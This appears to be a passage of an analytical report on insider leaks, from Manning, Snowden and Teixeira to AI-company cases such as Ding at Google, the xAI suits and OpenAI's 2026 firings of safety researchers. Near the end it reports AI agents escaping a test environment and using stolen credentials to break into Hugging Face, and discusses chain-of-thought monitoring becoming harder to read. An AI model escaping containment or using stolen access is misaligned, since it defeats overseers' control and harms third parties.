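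Given these dates, Clapper's testimony can't be why Snowden started copying, but he could have had the same conviction earlier. A co-worker from a previous posting, around 2009 or 2010, remembered Snowden saying that the government had overreached on surveillance and had no right to data on people's own computers. The remark, reported in the committee's own review, predates the quarrel. Another co-worker, however, recalled that Snowden defended Manning but had no qualms about the legality of the NSA's mission.

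All these recollections are second-hand. The committee interviewed neither Snowden nor his co-workers, to avoid disturbing a possible prosecution, and its staff relied on officials who had read reports of the co-workers' interviews. Barton Gellman, a journalist to whom Snowden had given documents, called the committee's summary "aggressively dishonest" in a reply carried by Common Dreams (2016). Gellman had an interest in the matter, but the review contains at least one overstatement. The committee wrote in the summary that Snowden never obtained a high-school equivalency diploma, but acknowledged in a footnote that one of his associates claimed to have seen official records of it.

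Edward Jay Epstein, in a 2017 book that ClearanceJobs summarises, argues that Snowden acted mainly from ego and was bitter about not getting a senior NSA post. Naming himself did bring Snowden recognition, but it also ended his career and made him much easier to prosecute, so it is poor evidence of vanity. His beliefs remain the best explanation for what he did with the files. The quarrel may explain why he began that July, and if he would not have begun without it, his motives were mixed.

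Snowden reached Moscow on 23 June 2013 and later received asylum. American prosecutors had charged him under the Espionage Act, but he has never stood trial. The House Intelligence Committee says he has been in contact with Russian intelligence services since he arrived. Snowden insists he has not shared the full set of documents with anyone. Even if the committee is right, contact after his arrival reveals little about why he began copying files a year earlier.

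### Teixeira

Teixeira was also an IT specialist, serving as an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard at an intelligence wing on Cape Cod. He was 21 when the FBI arrested him in April 2023. He had been sharing classified material with a small group on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, and others then spread it much further, as Good Morning America reported. Some documents showed that the United States could give Ukraine advance intelligence of Russian attacks, according to Task & Purpose, and others strained relations with South Korea and Israel. The Washington Times (2023) reported more than 40 images. The Washington Post reviewed about 300 photographs of classified documents from the group, most of which had never circulated outside it.

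Most of the evidence about Teixeira's motive comes from the group he shared the reports with. One member told the Post that Teixeira began by typing out classified reports for them, got annoyed when they paid too little attention, and threatened to stop. Later he posted photographs instead. The member said Teixeira impressed the others by seeming to know about world events in advance, but firmly rejected the idea that Teixeira was a whistleblower.

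There is some evidence that ideology motivated Teixeira. He complained to the group about government overreach, and his lawyers told the court that he had wanted to educate his friends about world events. But he did not try to get the documents published, and he doesn't seem to have picked them to expose any particular wrong. He kept going because a few people he liked were reading. That motive is ego in MICE terms, so he was neither an ideological insider nor a mercenary one.

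Teixeira's superiors had better warning than Manning's or Snowden's because they noticed his interest in the secrets themselves, which he did not need to read to maintain the network. According to Air Force memos that prosecutors filed in court, supervisors saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and told him to stop. In October they ordered him to stop what they called deep dives into intelligence, and in January 2023 a sergeant caught him looking at such material again.

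CBS News reports that the Air Force inspector general concluded that Teixeira alone was responsible for the leak, but that members of his unit had "enabled" it by failing to act properly after at least four security incidents. The inspector general found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was posting anything online. Some of those who knew most about the incidents kept the full details from security officials because they feared the officials would overreact.

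Investigators identified Teixeira after strangers reposted the documents on larger forums and the press noticed. A member of a Discord group told the FBI what he knew about the man who had posted them, and Discord's billing records gave the man's name and address. The FBI arrested Teixeira a week after the first newspaper story. He pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of retaining and transmitting national defence information, and that November a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years.

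### Who was supposed to know

Manning and Snowden both wanted the public to see what they had taken, so each needed someone to publish it. Publication did not require their names, though Snowden chose to give his. Teixeira was showing off to a few friends and wanted them to know the material came from him, which made him the easiest of the three to identify.

None of the three employers discovered the leak by monitoring its computers. The FBI learned of Manning from Lamo, the NSA learned of Snowden's leak at about the same time as newspaper readers, and the Air Force learned that Teixeira's documents were public when everyone else did. Some unpaid leakers may never be found out, since one who gave everything to a single discreet recipient would not be famous.

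### How far the cases apply to an AI company

Snowden and Teixeira had access to secrets because they looked after the systems that held them, and AI developers depend on people in the same position. An infrastructure engineer may never need to read a safety report or open a model's weights, but can often reach both, and may move very large files as part of ordinary work. Adkins kept an analyst he was worried about because he was short of analysts, and AI companies, which are often short of engineers, could reason the same way. Fox News' *Army pressed on why it kept trusting Manning* quotes an intelligence officer, Captain Casey Fulton, who testified that nobody can supervise analysts constantly and that the army has to trust them. AI companies can't supervise researchers constantly either, and have to trust them too.

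Leaks from AI companies differ more in how the law treats them. Prosecutors charged all three under the Espionage Act, which covers information relating to the national defence, whether or not the leaker was paid. In Manning's appeal, Hollander, Ward and colleagues (2018) complained in *Supplement to Petition for Grant of Review* that the trial judge had read that phrase to cover virtually anything to do with the military. Even so, courts have generally applied the act to information that the government keeps secret. A company's unreleased model or internal test results would usually fall outside it, unless the company was doing classified work. Federal trade-secret law does protect companies, but for ordinary commercial theft prosecutors must show that the thief intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically. That requirement fits an engineer who takes code to a rival much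 better than one who gives a test result to a newspaper.

The computer-crime charge against Manning would be even harder to repeat. She was entitled to read the diplomatic cables, but the judge convicted her of exceeding her authorised access because she had downloaded them with wget, which the army had not approved. Hollander and colleagues pointed out that a federal appeals court had rejected a similar theory in 2012, when a company sued an employee for downloading its files against its policy. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read the law narrowly, holding that it covers people who open files that are off limits to them but not people who misuse files they are allowed to open. An AI researcher who copies documents from a folder the whole team can read would therefore probably not break that law, but might break others and would almost certainly breach an employment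 contract.

An AI developer would find it easier to prove the value of a leaked model than the government did to prove the value of what Manning leaked, because the developer could at least point to what it had spent on training. To convict Manning of theft, prosecutors had to prove that the information was worth something, and they called a counterintelligence adviser to estimate what it would fetch on a "thieves' market". The adviser admitted that he had no training in valuing information and could not put a price on specific documents.

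AI developers also lack the government's security clearance system, though it is hard to say how much they lose by that. Snowden took two polygraphs in 2012. The first was inconclusive, and he passed the second. A background check the year before had found nothing against him, but the investigators never spoke to his former CIA supervisors, who had repeatedly counselled him about his behaviour. Their only character references came from his mother and his girlfriend. American law bars most private employers from using polygraphs, and companies can't consult the agencies' shared clearance database. But a company can remove someone's access in an afternoon, without the formal report that Manning's supervisors were reluctant to write.

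Military discipline has no real counterpart in a company. The army held Manning for more than three years before her sentence, including about nine months in conditions that her lawyers called solitary confinement, and it demoted Adkins. After Teixeira's arrest, the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels. It also removed the wing's commander and gave the work of Teixeira's intelligence group to other units, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). An AI company can dismiss people and sue them. But a researcher who loses faith in the company can also resign and say so publicly without taking any documents, whereas Manning could not simply resign. This probably prevents some leaks that an army would suffer.

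A leading AI developer also has far fewer people, with thousands of employees, whereas about five million people held American security clearances or were eligible for access under them in 2013. A developer can learn from the three cases how an unpaid leak might happen, but not how often to expect one. If Manning, Snowden and Teixeira had been the only serious unpaid leakers among five million people over 14 years, a company with 5,000 employees and the same rate of leaking would expect one such case in more than 4,000 years. That estimate is absurd, partly because there were other leakers in government and partly because these three are famous for how much damage they did.

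A small workforce makes a leaker easier to find. Hundreds of thousands of people could use SIPRNet when Manning copied the cables, and the army might have taken a long time to identify Manning without Lamo's tip. If a newspaper prints an AI company's memo that only 30 people could open, the company can question all 30, though 29 may be innocent.

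## What have insiders taken from AI developers for gain?

Most of the people accused of taking an AI developer's secrets planned to take a new job or start their own company, unlike Manning, Snowden and Teixeira. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 to work on its AI data centres. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Most of the other cases are allegations in lawsuits.

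### What Ding took

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding moved more than 2,000 pages of Google's trade secrets to a personal online account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips Google designs for AI, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In all, he uploaded 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages.

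None of these secrets was a model's weights. A small company couldn't have made Google's chips, but it could buy other chips and try to connect them the way Google did. Ding later proposed a business of that kind. His defence argued that the files would have been of little use to him, and an expert witness, Steve Novak, testified that it was very implausible that anyone could reproduce even part of Google's system from them. But prosecutors only had to show that the information was secret, protected and valuable because it was secret.

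The Wire China reconstructed Ding's dealings with Chinese companies from trial evidence, including his messages. In August 2020 he began writing to a recruiter in China, who later put him in touch with six Chinese companies. One turned him down because he lacked experience developing graphics processors. In May 2022 he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and that month he made the first upload covered by the charges. In June, Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. He accepted without telling Google and kept his job there.

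In August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's programmers about Google's internal document library. Ding suggested waiting until he was back in China. When Yuan asked whether the material was confidential, Ding replied that documents were "subject to such requirements, but knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. Many engineers would probably agree, although knowledge of a secret method is confidential too. His reply also makes it hard to believe that he thought the documents were his to keep.

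Early in 2023 Ding and Yuan tried to raise money for an AI supercomputer. Several investors declined, and one wanted more detail on how it would work. Ding left Rongshu that April and joined a start-up programme run by the investment firm MiraclePlus. In October he set up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and in November he sold MiraclePlus a 7% stake. While still a Google employee, he then told investors at a presentation in Beijing that Zhisuan would replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. In December he told a Google investigator that he had no other job. Google suspended his access later that month, after an outsider reported the presentation.

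Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them, but they alleged that a demonstration video he shared with MiraclePlus showed Google's technology rather than his own. The theft is therefore much better established than any leak to another person. But Ding was running a company that proposed to copy Google's system, so his own business was the most likely recipient.

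### The verdict and the appeals

The first indictment, in March 2024, charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. By the trial he faced seven, plus seven counts of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. The jury took less than three hours to convict him on all 14.

On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions for lack of such proof but let the seven theft convictions stand, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* describes his doubts at an earlier hearing. The evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September and October 2023, after he had finished taking the files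 in April. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have had the plan as early as May 2022.

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Each theft count carried up to ten years. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) says the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says Ding is appealing his conviction.

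In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets. This was a government decision, not a court finding. China's commerce ministry objected, saying the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing.

### Profit or loyalty?

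Some of what Ding wrote sounds patriotic. In late 2023 he applied to a Shanghai "talent plan", a government programme that encourages skilled people to move to China, and said he wanted to help the country reach the international level in computing infrastructure. His list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker. He also told the founder of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a Shanghai state-owned enterprise, was willing to invest 10 million yuan alongside MiraclePlus.

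But anyone applying for public money has a reason to write like that, and Ding applied about a year and a half after he started taking files. The state is also a large customer and investor in China, so a founder who cared only about profit might well have approached the same organisations.

Almost all the evidence from before May 2022 is about his career. He had been looking for a better position, on and off, for nearly two years, and he began taking files just as he got close to one. When the FBI arrested him, the US attorney, Ismail Ramsey, similarly said he had been secretly working "to enrich himself" and two Chinese companies.

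The U.S. Department of Justice published that remark in March 2024, nearly a year before it added the espionage charges. At the trial, a prosecutor told the jury that Ding wanted more from his career than he had.

Ding gave much the same explanation when FBI agents questioned him in January 2024, saying that he took notes "Only for my career". The jury never heard this statement, because the agents had not read him his rights. The statement is weaker evidence than his messages to the recruiter, since by then he had good reason to claim a career motive rather than a political one.

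On the evidence so far, Ding was therefore a mercenary insider. It is hard to imagine him taking the files without a job or company in prospect, though that job could easily have been in a country other than China. His ties to China probably affected where he looked for work, but wanting to work there doesn't mean he wanted to serve its government. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which sounds more like an opportunist than someone following a state's instructions.

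### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, breaking a California computer-crime law and committing fraud. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleges that Li sold about $7 million of his shares in the company, resigned three days later, and meant to take secrets about Grok to OpenAI. xAI also alleges that when it confronted him, he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken the secrets and tried to cover his tracks. The company says he took its entire code base.

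Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order on 2 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that his lawyer had already conceded that the judge would issue an order, but worried that complying with parts of it could incriminate Li in a possible criminal case. The claims against Li remain allegations, because a temporary restraining order keeps things as they are while a case proceeds and does not decide whether he stole anything.

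Later that month xAI sued OpenAI as well. It alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees to get the company's secrets, and had used generous pay to entice Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, to steal code, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had described what the employees did before they joined OpenAI, but nothing OpenAI itself did. xAI filed a new version in March, which she dismissed in June without allowing another. She reasoned that asking a candidate about past work is a routine part of hiring and doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

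At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would be enough to support a legal claim. Lin therefore rejected xAI's claims against OpenAI without deciding whether Li or Fraiture took anything.

The restraining order may have weakened xAI's case against OpenAI. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that specialises in such disputes, notes that OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer after the order. He never started work there, so xAI could not plausibly argue that OpenAI had used his files through him.

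If xAI's account of Li is accurate, he looks like a mercenary, but it is unclear what he would have gained from the files. The $7 million came from his own shares, and xAI did not allege that OpenAI required him to bring anything to get the job. He might have hoped the old code would help him in his new job. Some engineers may just want to keep a record of their work, which is what Ding's lawyers said he was doing.

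Even an AI company that can prove an engineer took its code may be unable to prove that a rival used it. Beck Reed Riden contrasts this problem with an earlier dispute over self-driving cars. WeRide accused two former executives of copying its source code for a new company, AllRide. AllRide demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after one of the executives left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. In 2019 a court found the evidence strong enough for a preliminary injunction. A sudden improvement would be less suspicious at a leading AI laboratory, because these laboratories all release new capabilities so often.

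### Other claims about departing employees

The self-driving industry also produced an early conviction. Anthony Levandowski left Google's car project in 2016 and founded a start-up that Uber soon bought. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to stealing one internal document. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. Uber had already settled a suit by Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, for shares worth about $245 million.

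In September 2025 Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, sued its competitor Mercor and a former employee who had moved there. Scale alleged that he had taken more than 100 confidential documents, many of them about customers. Mercor said it had no interest in Scale's secrets. The suit concerns commercial information, which a competitor's salespeople could use immediately but its engineers might not want.

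In January 2026, Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, parted with its own technology chief, Barret Zoph, who returned to OpenAI. Thinking Machines had raised concerns that he had shared information with competitors. OpenAI said it did not share those concerns, and a disputed allegation about a senior departure is poor evidence of a leak.

### People hired under false identities

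Ding was a genuine employee who began taking files three years into the job, but some remote workers deceive their employer from the start. North Korea sends out large numbers of IT workers who use stolen or invented identities to get jobs at foreign companies, and the government takes most of their pay. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, pleaded guilty to helping such workers, and in July 2025 an American judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. The scheme had placed workers at more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million.

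Most of these workers seem to want a salary, which does not require them to leak anything. But they have the same access as colleagues in the same job, and the FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied company code and demanded money for not releasing it. An indictment announced in June 2025 alleged that one had accessed export-controlled technical files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Prosecutors have described this as part of a scheme to earn money, though a state that obtained such files could also use them.

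In 2024, the security-training company KnowBe4 reported that it had hired a software engineer for its internal AI team who began loading malicious software as soon as his company laptop arrived. He had gone through four video interviews and passed a background check because he was using a real American's identity. KnowBe4 noticed the malicious software and said it lost no data. Chatbots have since made this kind of deception easier to keep up. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using its Claude models to pass technical interviews and then do the work.

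It is hard to say whether these people are insiders, because the employer authorised their access but thought they were somebody else. RAND's levels of attacker put operatives planted by a state well above an ordinary disgruntled employee, and that seems right for a worker backed by a government, even one with modest skills. Their motives don't fit the usual classes either, since the state wants money and the worker may have had little choice about going. They are better described as infiltrators, and counting them as mercenary insiders would make AI companies' own staff look less trustworthy than they are.

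### Which materials and recipients recur?

| Case | Material | Recipient, actual or intended | Job change? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Chip, network and supercomputer designs and software | His own start-up in China | Yes | Theft proved, espionage convictions overturned; both sides appealing |
| Li, xAI | Source code | OpenAI, according to xAI | Yes, but OpenAI withdrew the offer | Alleged |
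| Fraiture, xAI | Source code and internal materials | OpenAI, according to xAI | Yes | Alleged; suit against OpenAI dismissed |
| Former Scale AI employee | Customer documents | Mercor, a rival | Yes | Alleged |
| Levandowski, Google | A document about self-driving cars | His own start-up, then Uber | Yes | Proved by guilty plea, then pardoned; Waymo and Uber settled |
| Former WeRide executives | Self-driving source code | Their own start-up | Yes | Alleged; court granted a preliminary injunction |
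| Remote worker, defence contractor | Export-controlled technical files | Unclear | No, hired under a false identity | Alleged |

The insiders in the table took mostly code and technical documents, and none took the weights of a leading model. An engineer may be able to use code in the next job, but a respectable company would find it very hard to explain having a rival's weights. In all six cases involving ordinary employees, the recipient was a competitor or the insider's own start-up. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit a state, and no other case in the table establishes that a state received anything.

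All six also involved a change of job or a new company, but that figure overstates how often mercenary insiders leave. When an employee goes to a competitor, the company has a reason to check what they took, and a lawsuit can hurt the competitor as well as recover the files. The company would have neither reason to investigate an engineer who stayed for years and quietly sold documents to a foreign government.

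## What have insiders disclosed from AI developers out of conviction?

No court is publicly known to have convicted an AI developer's employee of leaking for a cause. The evidence comes mostly from reporters with anonymous sources, from companies that have fired employees, and from those employees. It is weaker than the evidence about Linwei Ding, whose uploads and messages a jury examined.

At least six convictions could lead someone at an AI developer to leak, and each would make different material worth disclosing.

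| Conviction | What a believer might disclose | Nearest public case |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone should have access to AI models | Weights, training code | No public case of an employee releasing weights |
| Artists and writers should control the use of their work | Lists of training data, messages about copying it | Nvidia's internal messages, 2024 (source's motive unknown) |
| AI companies should not help armies or surveillance | Contracts, customers' names, internal emails | Google's search engine for China, 2018 |
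| Another country has a stronger claim on one's loyalty | Whatever that country's government lacks, including weights | None proved; one OpenAI engineer faces a charge over a hidden recorder |
| AI systems may have feelings or interests | Conversations with a model, research on its welfare | Blake Lemoine, Google, 2022 |
| The company is hiding dangers | Test results, accident reports, plans for risky designs | Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 (source's motive unknown); OpenAI's firings of 2024 and 2026 (disputed) |

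### Open models

Many AI researchers think models should be open to everyone, and publishing a closed model's weights would be the most direct way to act on that belief. No employee of a leading developer appears to have done so. The LLaMA and Mistral weights both leaked after the developers had shared them with outsiders. Nobody has publicly identified the person who posted LLaMA, and Mistral's model appeared online under the name "Miqu".

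One reason may be that believers in openness can simply work for a company that publishes its weights, as Meta and Mistral have done. Another is that few employees can copy a leading model unnoticed.

The nearest thing to a leak about openness from inside a large developer is a Google memo that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in May 2023. In it, a Google researcher argued that free, open models were catching up with those of Google and OpenAI. SemiAnalysis said an anonymous person had shared the memo on a public Discord server. That person may have agreed with it or just found it interesting.

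### Creators' rights

Suchir Balaji worked at OpenAI for nearly four years, partly on collecting web data to train its models, and left in August 2024. That October he told the New York Times that the company was breaking copyright law by training on other people's work, and that chatbots did society more harm than good. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, describes a blog post Balaji published the same day. He went through the American legal tests for "fair use", which permits some copying without the owner's consent, and argued that ChatGPT could replace some of the sites it was trained on, such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. He also presented mathematical reasoning that he said could link a model's output to its training data.

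Balaji needed no secret documents for any of this, because the law is public and other researchers had already measured the fall in Stack Overflow's traffic. In its reply, OpenAI defended its use of "publicly available data" and did not accuse him of leaking. He did tell the Times that people at OpenAI had felt free to train a research project on any data. This drew on what he had seen there, and a strict confidentiality agreement might cover even that. But on the public evidence, he criticised his former employer without leaking from it.

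In November 2024 lawyers for the Times, which was suing OpenAI, told the court that Balaji had documents relevant to the case. Handing them over under the court's rules would not have been a leak either. Balaji died later that month. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, a finding his parents dispute.

Ed Newton-Rex, who ran the audio team at Stability AI, had resigned over the same issue a year earlier. Meyer writes that AI employees rarely go public with worries about copyright.

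In August 2024, the news site 404 Media published leaked internal messages and emails in which staff at Nvidia, which develops AI models as well as chips, discussed downloading enormous numbers of online videos to train a model. The source's motive is not public, and could have been a belief in creators' rights or a grudge against the company.

### Military and surveillance uses

In August 2018 the news site The Intercept used internal documents to reveal that Google was building a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. Only a few hundred people at Google knew about it. A source told The Intercept that they opposed companies helping governments oppress people and thought the public should know. About 1,400 employees then signed a letter demanding more openness about such projects. In 2019 a Google executive told the US Senate that the company had ended Dragonfly.

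This is fairly good evidence of conviction, because an anonymous source gets neither public credit nor a lighter sentence for claiming a noble motive, though they may still want the reporter to think well of them. Dragonfly was a search engine, but an employee could feel the same about a military AI contract. Earlier in 2018, reporters obtained internal emails about Project Maven, in which Google used AI to analyse American drone footage. Google decided not to renew that contract after thousands of employees objected.

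Most of those objectors signed a petition, and some resigned. A company can find it hard to distinguish such protest from leaking. In November 2019 Google fired four employees, some of whom had campaigned against its work for US border agencies. Google said the four had repeatedly searched for and distributed information outside the scope of their jobs, some of which then reached outsiders. The employees said Google was punishing them for organising. A year later, lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board accused the company of breaking labour law by firing one of the four.

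### National loyalty

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed unpublished research and business plans. The device was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he hid the device, and say cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it.

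The charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors can prove that without showing who was meant to hear the recordings, or why. Officials still treated the arrest as a national security matter, and the director of national intelligence spoke of "foreign threats" in the announcement.

There is little public evidence of a foreign recipient. In November, Alfozan's lawyer told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered agent for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors objected that their investigation was not finished, but a magistrate judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors have since asked a judge to return him to custody, citing his extensive ties to Saudi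 Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

Such ties might make it easier for him to flee, but they don't show that he acted out of loyalty to the country. Even if he planted the recorder, he could have meant to sell what it picked up or use it himself. There is also no public evidence that anyone outside OpenAI received a recording, so it's too early to call this a leak.

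### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, a former engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, is the clearest example of a named insider at an AI developer who disclosed something out of conviction. In 2021 he began testing LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot system, for prejudiced language, and his conversations with it persuaded him that it was sentient. In April 2022 he sent executives a document making the case. Managers looked into it and disagreed.

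Lemoine then looked for a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a House Judiciary Committee staff member. In June, Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. A few days later, the Washington Post told his story, and he posted online an edited transcript of conversations he and a colleague had with the model.

Lemoine wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. He argued for this inside the company first, then risked his job by making the disclosure under his own name. He may have enjoyed being the person who had noticed something so important, but he probably would not have published the transcript without believing what he said about it. Most experts thought he was wrong about LaMDA, but that doesn't mean he was insincere.

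Google fired Lemoine that July. It called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said he had persistently broken rules on protecting product information. Lemoine described the disclosure as sharing a discussion he had had with one of his co-workers. It was a leak by the definition used here, because Google had not authorised it and LaMDA was not open to the public.

The leak also had little technical value. Google had described LaMDA's design in a research paper that January, and no rival could have rebuilt the system from a chat transcript. There is no other public case of someone leaking for the sake of an AI system.

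### Alarm about safety

An employee who thinks an AI model is dangerous might want to disclose a test result, an accident or a decision to release the model anyway. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages about what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. Its examples of acceptable behaviour included "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. In 2024 the news site Vox obtained OpenAI's exit agreements, which restricted what former staff could say. The sources of both leaks have stayed anonymous, so concern for the public is a natural explanation but not a confirmed one.

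In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI more capable than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Silicon UK noted that OpenAI had investigated internally before firing them, but neither outlet could say what the two men had allegedly leaked. Little about the accusation against Izmailov has come out since.

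In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo in 2023 warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its weights and methods. He said he shared the memo with members of the board after a serious security incident, and the company reprimanded him for it. The blogger thezvi, summarising Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8*, describes what followed as a "fishing expedition" for a reason to fire him.

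OpenAI told Aschenbrenner that it had fired him for sending three outside researchers a document about how to prepare for advanced AI, on which he wanted comments. He said that he had checked it for sensitive details first and that colleagues shared such documents all the time. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he considered public knowledge. He also said OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not sent the memo to the board.

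OpenAI denied that it fired him over his security concerns, and disputed his description of its security. Other employees shared some of his worries. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Their account makes his memo look less unusual, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI fired him.

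The memo was not a leak, because board members are entitled to hear about a company's security. The document he sent outside the company could have been one, but if his account is complete, he at most misjudged a single line while asking for advice. OpenAI has not published the document or said what else it found.

### OpenAI's dismissal of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

The most recent case also involves safety researchers who talked to outsiders. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers monitor it for signs that a model is about to do something harmful. In a July 2025 paper, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and their coauthors described this method as useful but fragile, because a change in a model's design could make the reasoning unreadable. All three were working on safety at OpenAI by 2026.

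In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) says the agents then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and Korbak became METR's technical contact at the company. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, a former chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, to help review the agents' logs.

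On 1 September, The Information published an article about Astra, OpenAI's new model. The article described a design that improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source.

According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of the researchers had been exchanging disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected that they had told him about its model designs. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI*, an Italian summary of the same account, adds that OpenAI thought Greenblatt had passed the details to The Information. Greenblatt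 denies receiving any sensitive information from Korbak or Balesni, and denies giving any to The Information.

The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation that the paper did not name. In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not specify the information.

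### What the three researchers say

A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They write that they were not the source for the Astra article and do not know who was. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo that somebody had shared. They say OpenAI never raised the rumour with them, and they believe it is based on a mistake.

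Each of them reports a different reason for the dismissal. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him orally, never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. The letter adds that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that he made every effort to follow them.

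Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had permission to use the account for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

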